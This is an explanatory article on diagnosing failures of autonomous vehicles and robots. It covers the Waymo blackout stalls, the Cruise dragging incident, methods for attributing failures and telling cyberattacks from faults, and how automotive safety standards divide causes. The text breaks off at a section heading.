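On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cut off electricity to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars normally ask remote staff for confirmation only occasionally. During the blackout, they sent more requests than the staff could promptly answer. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped well at first, and that the staff became overloaded as the blackout continued into the evening.

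A small increase in requests can have this effect. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Cars wait only briefly when 15 requests arrive each minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The staff are working as fast as before, and each car is following its usual rules.

Figures on the stalled cars took months to emerge. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo admitted only to a "small number of instances" of obstructing emergency vehicles at a state hearing in January. After a city hearing on 2 March, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) instead describes the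 figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, also counts stoppages. Stoppages seems the right description, because Jacobs' *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at a little over 800 cars, so some must have stopped more than once.

People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

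People named different causes afterwards. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark lights. That may explain the gridlock as a whole, but not why an empty car would wait in a junction. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the stops in junctions and traffic lanes show why the industry needs a minimum standard for the state in which a car may stop.

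The timing partly supports Koopman's view. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Waymo was still operating in the city at 4 p.m. and paused service at 6 p.m., 14 minutes after the mayor texted its chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. An earlier pause would have left fewer cars on the streets when the queue grew.

The confirmation requests are harder to classify. Asking for help at a confusing junction is a sensible precaution for a single car, but it made the fleet vulnerable because one blackout could prompt hundreds of cars to ask at once. Cyprus Mail reports that Waymo had set up the process early in its deployment and was adapting it to its current scale. The rule may have been sound when Waymo adopted it and become a vulnerability as the fleet grew, so it is not obvious when the fault began.

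Avizienis and colleagues measure one system's trust in another by how little the first does to tolerate the second's failures. By this measure, a car that can only wait for its remote staff to answer trusts them completely, even if nobody chose that arrangement.

Waymo told the March hearing that it can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars don't need to request remote help at traffic lights that have lost power. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations. Waymo's remedy is cheaper, but it covers only the kind of surge in requests that has already happened. Backup staff could also help after a flood or an earthquake, though neither remedy would work if the disaster disabled the mobile network.

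### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling out of traffic can be a sensible response to a side collision, but this car should have stayed still because a person was under it.

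The robotaxi would not have dragged the woman without both the human driver's collision with her and the software's misjudgement. Her earlier injuries did not depend on the software, because the human driver hit her before the robotaxi was involved. An investigator therefore has to specify which harm to explain before asking what caused it.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. For its engineers, the car's misjudgement was the cause worth acting on, because Cruise cannot stop human drivers from hitting pedestrians. The police had good reason to focus instead on the driver who fled.

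The misjudgement looks like a functional insufficiency, with the first collision as part of the triggering condition. Nobody was attacking the robotaxi, even if the human driver committed a crime. The situation also wasn't as far beyond a reasonable specification as the falling concrete block was, since Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

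Cyprus Mail links the accident to Cruise losing its permit and eventually ending its operations. But California's motor-vehicle department also accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging properly. Cruise's dealings with regulators were therefore among the causes of the permit loss, and better collision detection would not have corrected them.

### The earliest error and the but-for test

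One rule for assigning a cause is to choose the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues used such a rule to label failures in teams of language-model programs. Their best automatic method for finding the step containing that error was right only about 14% of the time.

This rule gives a single answer when a log has a definite beginning, but events on a street have no such beginning. In the Cruise collision, the pedestrian had entered the crossing against the signal, so under the rule her mistake could count as the cause of the dragging. That finding would not help Cruise prevent another dragging. In the blackout, Waymo's confirmation process existed before the fire, but it is unclear whether the process was an error at the time.

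Lawyers often use the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, the fire and the confirmation process each count as a cause of the cars stalling, and the limited number of remote staff probably does too. The test therefore produces a list of causes, and someone still has to choose among them.

The but-for test can also miss causes. In a standard law-school example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Some courts avoid this result by asking whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

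### Removing one corruption at a time

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, turn the but-for question into a number for robots whose camera images are degraded by fog, blur or poor light. They define the attribution of a corruption k as the fall in failure risk if someone removed it and left everything else alone:

Δₖ = r(c) − r(c without k)

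Here c is the set of corruptions present and r is the probability that the robot fails. Suppose two robots have to pick up a cup. Glare and blur make robot A fail only when they occur together, while either one alone makes robot B fail.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither corruption | 0% | 0% |
| Risk with glare only | 0% | 100% |
| Risk with blur only | 0% | 100% |
| Risk with both | 100% | 100% |
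| Fall in risk from removing glare | 100 points | 0 points |
| Fall in risk from removing blur | 100 points | 0 points |
| Fall in risk from removing both | 100 points | 100 points |

For robot A, removing either corruption removes the whole risk, so the two attributions add up to 200%. The total exceeds 100% because each attribution measures the benefit of one repair and the benefits overlap, so the attributions can't serve as shares of the blame. An engineer can make whichever repair is cheaper. For robot B, both attributions are zero even though the robot always fails, just as neither fire counts as a cause of the burned house.

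Measuring these effects directly would require running a robot many times with and without each corruption. Sobolewski and colleagues instead train a network to predict failure from the camera image and the instruction. The network represents the scene separately from the corruptions, with one block of numbers for each known type of corruption. To simulate removing a corruption, they set its block to zero and have the network recalculate the risk of failure.

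They trained it on simulated runs of two robot models, OpenVLA and π0.5, with 2,500 for each. One result for OpenVLA closely resembles the case of robot B. When the lighting and the camera's viewpoint had both changed, correcting the lighting alone reduced the estimated risk by 0.04 and correcting the viewpoint alone reduced it by 0.19, but correcting both reduced it by 0.86. An engineer who tried one repair at a time might wrongly conclude that neither was worth making.

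If somebody needs shares that add up, for example to divide the cost of an accident, the Shapley value from game theory provides them. It introduces the causes one at a time, records how much each adds to the risk, and averages over every possible order. For the OpenVLA example:

lighting: ½ × [(0.86 − 0.19) + 0.04] = 0.355

viewpoint: ½ × [(0.86 − 0.04) + 0.19] = 0.505

These add up to 0.86. But the Shapley value gives glare and blur 50% each for both robot A and robot B, so it doesn't show that one repair is enough for A and useless for B. This makes it better suited to splitting costs than to choosing a repair.

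With several corruptions present, the network's estimates for OpenVLA differed from the measured effects by 0.10 on average. Three commercial vision-language models, which scored each corruption's responsibility from 0 to 10, were off by 0.24 to 0.31 after conversion to the same scale. The better ones detected more than 90% of corruptions, so their main difficulty was estimating which corruptions mattered to this robot. In tests on a real arm, near-darkness raised the failure rate by 96 percentage points and a distracting object raised it by only 4, but one of the commercial models gave the object a score equivalent to 35 points.

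The evidence is weaker for individual failures, which are what an investigator usually has to explain. Sobolewski and colleagues compared their estimates with average failure rates for each combination of corruptions, so an estimate could match the average and still be wrong about a particular run. The tests on the real arm also included only 25 runs per condition. The method covers only types of corruption labelled during training, so it has no block to set to zero for an unfamiliar cause.

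Correctly attributing a failure to a lack of light would still not be enough to determine its source, because restoring the light reduces the risk by the same amount whether a bulb failed or an intruder switched it off.

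## Telling an attack from a fault

To find out whether a bulb failed or an intruder switched off the light, an investigator has to look beyond the robot's camera images and check, for example, the bulb or the record of who entered the building.

Detecting an anomaly, a departure from expected behaviour, is a separate task from identifying its cause. Residual tests show that a reading differs from its prediction, and a detector such as RoboADS can identify the sensor responsible, but a loose sensor may set off the same alarm as one under attack. Bulusu warns that attacks are often precise and intermittent, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary disturbances by statistics alone. He also lists poor forensic visibility, a lack of records that connect a machine's software to its physical behaviour, as one of four structural gaps in the field.

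### The direction of a disturbance

Faults and attacks sometimes push a machine in different directions. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, turn this into a test. In their model, the state x changes at the rate

ẋ = Ax + Bu + η

The matrix A describes how the system behaves when left alone, B describes how the commands u act on it, and η is an unknown disturbance. An attacker who tampers with the commands adds α to u, so η = Bα. A fault of size f acts through a different matrix, E, so η = Ef. Engineers can work out E in advance by studying how each part fails and the effects of each failure.

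The first step is to estimate η. The software runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and continually corrects the copy's state towards the measured one. Once the two states match, the average correction needed to keep them matched equals η, because η is the only influence missing from the copy.

The second step compares the estimate with the range of each matrix, which is the set of all disturbances that the matrix can produce. Roy and Dey define a distinguishability metric:

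M(η) = (distance from η to the range of B) − (distance from η to the range of E)

If M is positive, the disturbance is closer to the possible faults, so the test labels it a fault. If M is negative, the test labels it an attack. If M is zero, the test is inconclusive.

Their example has two states, one command and one kind of fault, with B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5). Each range is then a line through the origin. A fault of size 1 gives η = (2, 5), which lies on the fault line. Its distance from the attack line is

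|3 × 5 − 2 × 2| / √(3² + 2²) = 11 / √13 ≈ 3.05

so M is +3.05. An attack of size 1 gives η = (3, 2), which lies on the attack line and 11 / √29 ≈ 2.04 from the fault line, so M is −2.04.

Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack, and the metric settled on the correct sign both times. But in the fault case, it was zero or negative for the first 0.2 seconds, while the estimate was still settling. A vehicle that acted on the first negative value would have responded to the fault as if it were an attack.

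The two lines are about 35 degrees apart, so the estimated direction can be off by about 17 degrees before the label changes. Small disturbances are the hardest to label, because the same amount of noise changes their estimated direction more.

### When the directions coincide

The test assumes that the system measures every state correctly and that a fault and an attack never occur together. If a fault and an attack, each of size 1, occur together, η is (5, 7) and M is 3.05 − 2.04 = +1.01, so the test reports a fault and misses the attack. An attacker who waited for a fault could add an attack almost 1.5 times its size without changing the label.

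The test also has no label for a third cause. Suppose a gust of wind pushes only the first state, so that η = (1, 0). This point is 0.55 from the attack line and 0.93 from the fault line, so the test labels the gust an attack. An engineer could add a rule that rejects disturbances beyond some distance from both lines, but would have to choose that distance.

Roy and Dey also describe attacks that mimic faults, but their condition for exact mimicry is too weak. They require an attack α = B†Ef to exist, where B† is the generalised inverse of B. Such an α always exists, because the formula gives the attack whose effect is closest to the fault's. In the example, α is 16/13, or about 1.23. Its effect is (3.69, 2.46), well away from the fault's effect of (2, 5), and M is −2.51, so the test correctly labels it an attack. Exact mimicry also requires Ef to lie in the range of B, but their corollary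 doesn't state this. No attack can mimic the fault exactly in this example, because the two lines cross only at the origin.

In other machines, an attacker can easily meet this condition. If the attacker can push every state independently, the range of B includes every possible disturbance. The distance to that range is then always zero, so M is exactly zero for every fault. An attacker who controls only one channel can still mimic any fault in that channel. For example, brakes that deliver 30% less force than the software commands have the same effect as an intruder who reduces every braking command by 30%.

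Sensor faults and attacks can also produce the same readings. For example, a failing receiver and a spoofer can both add 10 metres to the same position reading. A program that receives identical readings in both cases will give the same answer. A better calculation on those readings won't help, so telling the two apart requires other evidence.

### Timing, and both ends of a link

How long an error lasts is one piece of evidence for whether an attack or a fault caused it. In 2015 Junkil Park, James Weimer, Insup Lee and colleagues proposed a way to detect sensor attacks when sensors also have brief faults, such as a satellite receiver losing accuracy in a tunnel. For each sensor, they set a limit on how far a good reading may be from the true value, and on how many readings in a given period may exceed that limit.

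Suppose two position sensors may each give up to three bad readings in any 20. Whenever they disagree by more than their limits allow, at least one of them is wrong. Six disagreements in 20 readings could occur with both sensors within their allowance, but seven mean that at least one has exceeded it, and the method treats this as an attack. A third sensor can help show which one is responsible.

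An error allowance separates short errors from long ones, which isn't quite the same as separating faults from attacks. A receiver that breaks permanently will exceed its allowance even though nobody has attacked it, while an attacker who falsifies only three readings in 20 will stay within it.

When an operator controls a machine over a network, comparing estimates from both ends of the link can help tell an attack from a fault. Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, run matching filters at both ends. For a remotely controlled robot, the filter on the robot would use the commands that arrive and the sensors' original readings. The filter at the control station would use the commands the operator sends and the readings that arrive there. A worn motor affects both filters equally, so the difference between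 their estimates doesn't change. If somebody changes data on the link, the filters receive different data and their estimates diverge.

The comparison can reveal even a covert attack, in which an intruder alters the commands and then edits the readings sent back to hide the result. Additional detectors on the robot's side react to faults, so the method, unlike Roy and Dey's test, allows for a fault and an attack at the same time.

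The method works only if the attacker can't reach all the channels between the filters. Taheri and colleagues also assume that attacks occur only on communication links. A spoofed satellite signal is already false when the robot's receiver measures it, so both filters get the same wrong position and the method would classify the attack as a fault.

### From a crash back to the code

After a crash, investigators have more time but may lack the right records. An ordinary flight log shows a drone's position and speed, but not what its control program was doing. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents MAYDAY, which adds a log of the program's execution and a map of how the variables in the drone's controllers influence each other. MAYDAY finds the controller that went wrong first, then traces those influences backwards through the program.

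In one simulated accident, a drone collects a package and its operator increases a controller gain to keep up speed with the extra weight. The drone flies straight without trouble, but then makes a 90-degree turn, becomes unstable and crashes. The gain changed at step 13,938 of the control loop, but the velocity controller didn't go wrong until step 23,267. An investigator who looked only at the moments before the crash would miss the change. MAYDAY traced the crash to 89 lines of code, which included the bug. The program accepted any gain without checking that it was safe.

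Kim and colleagues simulated ten accidents based on real bugs in ArduPilot, a popular open-source drone program. For each accident, MAYDAY narrowed the search to between 22 and 137 lines of code, which always included the bug. This left 7 to 50 basic blocks (short stretches of code that run from start to finish without branching) to inspect, compared with more than 4,000 for a method without the program log. The extra logging takes up at most 1.3 gigabytes in a 30-minute flight, which fits easily on a memory card.

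Four of the bugs remained in a later version of ArduPilot because the patches checked the gains before take-off but not when somebody changed them in flight. The developers replied that adding every missing check might make the program too large for some of the small controllers it runs on.

MAYDAY finds the bug that led to a crash, but not whether someone triggered it on purpose. Kim and colleagues point out that all ten accidents could happen by mistake or through an attack. For example, an operator might enter an unsafe gain by accident, and an intruder might send the same number deliberately. The same patch prevents both. To find out who sent the command, investigators can compare the ground station's log with the drone's. If the drone received a command that the station never sent, that suggests an outsider sent it. If a malicious employee sent it from the station, the logs will match.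 MAYDAY is also unsuitable for investigating sensor spoofing, because the cause is in the sensing, not the control program.

Some drones continue to learn during flight, so the model at the time of a crash may differ from the one at takeoff. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) addresses crashes where nobody can recover the wreck. During the flight, the drone sends selected parts of its changing model to the ground. After a crash, investigators work out which parts of the software were involved in the final manoeuvres and test whether somebody poisoned the model. In one scenario, the enemy puts a marker on tanks, and the drone learns to follow the tanks by that marker. It loses its target when the enemy removes the marker.

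Huang and colleagues tested the method on 48 simulated crashes, all caused by a poisoned model, and it correctly attributed 95.8% of them to the model. This figure doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly report an attack after an ordinary crash. According to Georgia Tech, where the researchers work, the method also distinguished attacks from environmental and mechanical causes. It may still be unclear whether anyone intended the flaw in a model. If every tank in an area happened to carry the same antenna, a drone could learn to rely on the antenna without anyone having planned this.

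### Logs and measurements together

Another approach is to record the same quantity at several points and find where it changed. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for energy systems, such as networks of solar panels and batteries, not robots. It compares a sensor's own record with the network packet that carried the reading and the log of the program that used it.

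| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All three agree, but the value is abnormal | a fault in the system |
| The packet and the program's log agree with each other but not with the sensor's record | false data inserted on the network |
| A value changes unexpectedly inside the program | an attack that corrupts the program's memory |

In one of five case studies, the sensor recorded a magnitude of 1,156,740, while the network packet and the program's log both contained 1,430,308. Something had changed the number between the sensor and the program, which suggested an attack on the network.

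In another case, the method missed a fault because an attacker had altered the faulty reading. The fault produced an abnormal reading of 1,972,302, and the attacker then changed the packet to 1,896,739, about 4% lower. Because the records no longer agreed, the analysis classified the event as false data. This was partly right, but operators who relied on it would look for an intruder while the equipment stayed broken. Roy and Dey assume that this combination of a fault and an attack does not occur.

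Ahsan and colleagues built the five case studies from synthetic events. A human analyst still selects the relevant parts of the program and draws the conclusion. The case studies demonstrate the idea but can't provide an error rate.

The method could also misclassify the cause of the delivery vehicle's 10-metre position error. A spoofed signal is false before the receiver records anything, so all three records would agree and the attack would look like a system fault. The coordinate bug changes values inside the program, so it could look like memory corruption. The records show where a value went wrong, and the analyst has to infer the cause from that.

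An intruder who edits a system's software logs could make a break-in look like a harmless maintenance problem, as Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity*. They propose checking those logs against a separate hardware record of the processor's steps, but haven't yet fully integrated the design.

### Narrowing down the 10-metre error

For the delivery vehicle, a few checks would distinguish the four causes better than any analysis of the original reading. The table shows what would happen to the error after each check.

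| Check | Reflection off a building | Ageing receiver | Coordinate bug | Spoofed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a new receiver | remains | disappears | remains | remains |
| Recalculate the position with independent software | remains | remains | disappears | remains |
| Return to the same spot at another time of day | changes | probably remains | remains | remains only if the transmitter is still on |

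The first two checks identify the ageing receiver and the bug. The third is less decisive, because a spoofer may have switched off or moved the transmitter. But GPS satellites return to nearly the same positions in the sky about four minutes earlier each day, so a reflection tends to recur on the same schedule. A receiver with several antennas can also measure where the signals come from. Genuine signals arrive from many parts of the sky, while those from a single spoofing transmitter all arrive from one direction.

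These checks can take days, which is acceptable for an investigation but too slow for a vehicle that has to respond within a second. Other vehicles can provide some of the same evidence sooner. If a second vehicle with a different receiver model records the same jump on the same street, a fault in the first vehicle's receiver is probably not the cause.

### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate classifier can give mostly false warnings if attacks are rare. Suppose that one anomaly in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are faults, and that a classifier labels 99% of each correctly. Out of 100,000 anomalies, 100 are attacks, and it identifies 99 of them. It also labels 1% of the 99,900 faults as attacks, which is 999 false warnings. The probability that an attack label is correct is therefore

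99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Overall accuracy hides this problem. A program that labelled every anomaly a fault would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than the classifier, but it would never find an attack.

If a second test is equally accurate, makes its errors independently and also indicates an attack, the probability of an attack rises from 9% to about 91%. A second test that misreads the same glitch in the same way as the first adds no information. This is a reason to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a receiver's residual and the direction its signals come from.

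The share of anomalies that are attacks also varies. Where someone regularly interferes with satellite signals, it might be one in ten, and a single attack label from the same classifier would then be right about 92% of the time. An operator therefore shouldn't use the same threshold everywhere. The share is also hard to estimate, partly because some attacks are mistaken for faults and not counted as attacks.

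The rarity of attacks also makes classifiers harder to build. Ahsan and colleagues note that failures of any kind are infrequent, so training data are scarce and unevenly divided between faults and attacks, which especially hinders classifiers that learn from labelled examples.

### What a wrong label costs

A 9% chance of an attack can still justify treating an anomaly as one. If p is the probability of an attack, that response makes sense when

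p × (cost of missing an attack) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false warning)

If the probability of an attack is 9%, responding to a warning is justified only when missing an attack would do about ten times as much harm as responding to a false warning. Inspecting one vehicle for an afternoon is probably justified if an intruder could otherwise control its brakes. Stopping a fleet of 3,000 vehicles may not be, though a missed attack would also do more harm if the intruder could reach all of them.

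If an engineer mistakes an attack for a fault, the repair may not work. Restarting a computer clears a flipped bit in its working memory, but if an intruder has altered the stored firmware, the restart loads the altered version. Restarting also erases the working memory, which may contain the best evidence of the break-in. An engineer who suspects an intrusion should save the contents of that memory first, then reinstall the software from a trusted copy and replace any secret keys the intruder may have copied.

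Mistaking a fault for an attack can also cause harm. Disconnecting a vehicle from the network may keep an intruder out, but it also cuts off the remote staff and the software update that might fix an ordinary bug. A vehicle that ignores a working sensor loses information. If it discards one of three position sensors by mistake, it has no third reading to settle a disagreement between the other two. An attacker could try to cause this by making a working sensor look compromised. A safe stop avoids some of these problems, but an attacker may want the vehicle to stop.

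The vehicle can delay some of these decisions because slowing down, giving the doubtful reading less weight and saving the logs are sensible first responses to all four causes of the 10-metre error.

### Recovery matched to the diagnosis

A vehicle that discards every sensor when it detects an attack loses good information along with the bad. DeLorean, the system in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022), first tries to work out which sensors an attacker has targeted. It uses a factor graph, a diagram of how quantities affect each other, to connect the sensors to physical states such as position and rotation. When an attack causes errors in those states, DeLorean looks for the sensors that best explain the errors. It then removes those sensors from the control loop and uses earlier states to estimate what they would have measured,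 while the vehicle keeps using the other sensors.

In tests on four real and two simulated vehicles, DeLorean completed the mission in 93% of cases. It also succeeded against stealthy attacks, and it used modest amounts of computing, memory and battery power. This is evidence that a vehicle can often continue safely once it has identified which readings to ignore.

A drone might reach its destination by flying through restricted airspace, so a good recovery depends on more than arriving. In 2024 Pritam Dash and colleagues presented SpecGuard, which trains a recovery controller to respect mission limits, such as those on altitude, speed and permitted area, while the vehicle's sensors are under attack.

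DeLorean's diagnosis identifies the affected sensor but doesn't determine whether an attack or a fault caused the errors. If a broken gyroscope produced the same errors as an attack, ignoring it would probably also be right. The difference matters more when the vehicle has to decide whether to use the sensor again. A spoofed satellite receiver works normally again once the vehicle has left the spoofer's range, so the vehicle can start using it after a few checks. But an ageing receiver may pass the same checks and fail again ten minutes later, and an attacker could stop transmitting until the vehicle is using the receiver again.

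## How safety assessment uses the classes

A vehicle maker has to choose most of its protections before the vehicle is on the road, so a safety assessment lists the failures that could happen, rates how likely and how harmful each would be, and identifies the ones that need more protection. International standards for road vehicles divide this work by the source of the failure.

### Three standards

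ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including random hardware failures and bugs. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. ISO/SAE (2021) present it as a common basis for companies throughout the supply chain, which must keep up with changing attack methods.

The four causes of the 10-metre position error fall under all three standards.

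| Cause | Standard |
|---|---|
| Ageing receiver | ISO 26262 |
| Coordinate bug | ISO 26262 |
| Reflection off a building | ISO 21448 |
| Spoofed signal | ISO/SAE 21434 |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) maps sensor faults similarly, placing hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental ones such as reflected signals under ISO 21448. Some faults don't clearly belong under either standard. A cracked lens is a hardware fault, but it may do no harm until moisture gets in and condenses. A sensor that loses its calibration with age could fall under either standard, depending on the analysis.

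The introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), states that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault. ISO separates the two because they need different measures. An engineer who follows ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle is safe if it does what its designers intended, and so has no reason to question what they intended.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that engineers have to keep two sets of documents consistent. It also finds no method in ISO 26262 for validating a safety concept when the sensors are noisy, as all real sensors are. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour in ISO 26262, but from hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle in ISO 21448. If a car brakes unnecessarily, the cause determines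 which definition applies.

Dividing the work can also hide combinations of causes. Conrad and Schildbach (2024) examine a motion planner under ISO 21448 in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*. They assume that its map is always accurate and exclude actuator failures because those belong to functional safety, which ISO 26262 covers. This is reasonable for one analysis, but a planner that leaves just enough room for good brakes leaves too little for worn ones. The planner and brakes have to be checked together, because the engineer who assesses the brakes may assume that the planner's distances are adequate.

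### The table of hazard sources

The introduction to ISO 21448 contains a table that assigns the causes of hazardous events to standards. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Source | Cause | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| System | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| System | Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| System | Confusing controls and displays | ISO 21448 and European design principles |
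| System | Direct harm from a technology, such as a lidar beam that damages eyes | Specific standards |
| External factor | Foreseeable misuse by users or other people on the road | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| External factor | Attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| External factor | Roadside equipment, other vehicles' messages and external systems | Several, including ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
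| External factor | Surroundings, such as weather and electromagnetic interference | Several, including ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |

The first column resembles the boundary viewpoint of Avizienis and colleagues, but the table has no row for a malicious fault inside the system. A backdoor planted by a supplier's employee isn't an external factor once the car is built, and "faults in electrical and electronic systems" suggests accidental faults. An assessor would probably assess the backdoor under ISO/SAE 21434, since that standard covers suppliers.

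Some events, such as glare that blinds a camera, belong in two rows, but this overlap matters little when readers use the table to choose which standard to consult.

Deliberate acts that involve no hacking are harder to classify. ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats or deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. Activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on robotaxis, exploiting a predictable reaction of the cars without touching their software. This could count as foreseeable misuse by other people on the road, as abuse that ISO 21448 excludes, or as an attack, so the team working on each standard could reasonably leave the problem to another team.

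Shimizu and colleagues found a similar gap for attacks on sensors. The 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 covered sensor limits but not security. ISO/SAE 21434 treated security as a risk-management process, without detailing specific threats such as radar jamming.

The environment can also cause failures. According to the survey *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a self-driving car should tolerate some bad driving by others, and a car that can't has a functional insufficiency. If the bad driving exceeds what the operational design domain allows for, the car has left its domain instead. Zhang, Tao and colleagues know of no method for defining a domain completely, so this boundary is vague.

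### Braking for an obstacle that isn't there

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) on a motorway, 20 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared for an obstacle that isn't there. If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, he would need 30 metres more than the front car to stop, but he has only 20, so he hits it.

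A failing radar component, a bridge that the radar detects as a stopped lorry, or a false echo from an attacker could each make a car brake unnecessarily. The danger to the driver behind is the same, but the three standards assess it differently.

To assess the radar fault under ISO 26262, the assessor rates how badly people could be hurt (severity, S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (exposure, E0 to E4), and how well the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (2021) describes how these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for each safety goal. The levels run from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements. If no rating is zero, the assessor can add the three numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives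 D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

A rear-end collision at motorway speed can kill, so the severity is S3. Cars have traffic close behind them for more than a tenth of their driving time, so the exposure is E4. If the driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, and between 90% and 99% of drivers would do so in time, the controllability is C2. The total is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, or ASIL C, for which the standard's target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 10 million hours.

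If the front car has no driver, nobody in it can cancel the braking, and avoiding a crash depends on the driver behind, who can't stop in time. With the same radar, the controllability rating becomes C3, the level becomes D, and the hardware target becomes ten times stricter. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew.

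Many car radars measure distance and speed well but height poorly. When a slope points the beam at a steel bridge, the echo can look like one from a stationary vehicle on the road. The insufficiency is the radar's poor height measurement, and the triggering condition is the slope and the bridge together. ISO 21448 has a similar example, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle.

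As Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, the assessor first considers the harm unintended hard braking could do, whatever causes the braking. If the ratings for severity and controllability are both above zero, the assessor looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, estimates how often they would lead to the hazard, and compares the estimate with an acceptance criterion. The standard assigns no ASIL to the insufficiency.

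Suppose one bridge in 100,000 misleads this radar, and the average car passes five bridges an hour. The average rate is then one false braking in 20,000 hours, which is 500 times the hardware target for ASIL C. But most drivers will never pass such a bridge, while a commuter who drives under one every morning and evening will experience false braking twice a day. The fleet average hides this difference, so the assessor also needs to know how the events are distributed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* adds that ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn a limit for the whole vehicle into a requirement that engineers can verify for one component.

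For the false echo, an assessor using ISO/SAE 21434 rates the attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how easy it would be to carry out. One accepted method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, equipment and opportunity an attacker would need. LDRA's *ISO/SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity*, a page by a company that sells software-testing tools, compares the resulting risk value with an ASIL. ISO/SAE 21434 takes its ratings of harm to people from ISO 26262, so the collision's severity rating carries over. The assessor also considers financial, operational and privacy damage.

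Sending a convincing false echo takes special equipment and skill, and the attacker has to be near the car. An assessor might therefore rate the attack's feasibility as low, at least until someone sells a cheap device that automates it. Feasibility also differs from frequency, since almost anyone could drop a brick from a motorway bridge but few people do.

One protection works against all three causes. The car may brake hard for only half a second unless a second sensor confirms the obstacle. In that time it slows by 4 metres per second, and the gap to the car behind shrinks by 1 metre. The driver behind then has nearly five seconds before reaching the front car. An assessor who considers only one cause may undervalue this limit because they miss its benefit against the other two.

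However, the limit also makes the car stop braking for a real obstacle if fog hides it from the camera. An attacker could produce the same result by blinding the camera. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this kind of conflict with a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire.

### Why fault rates don't carry over to attacks

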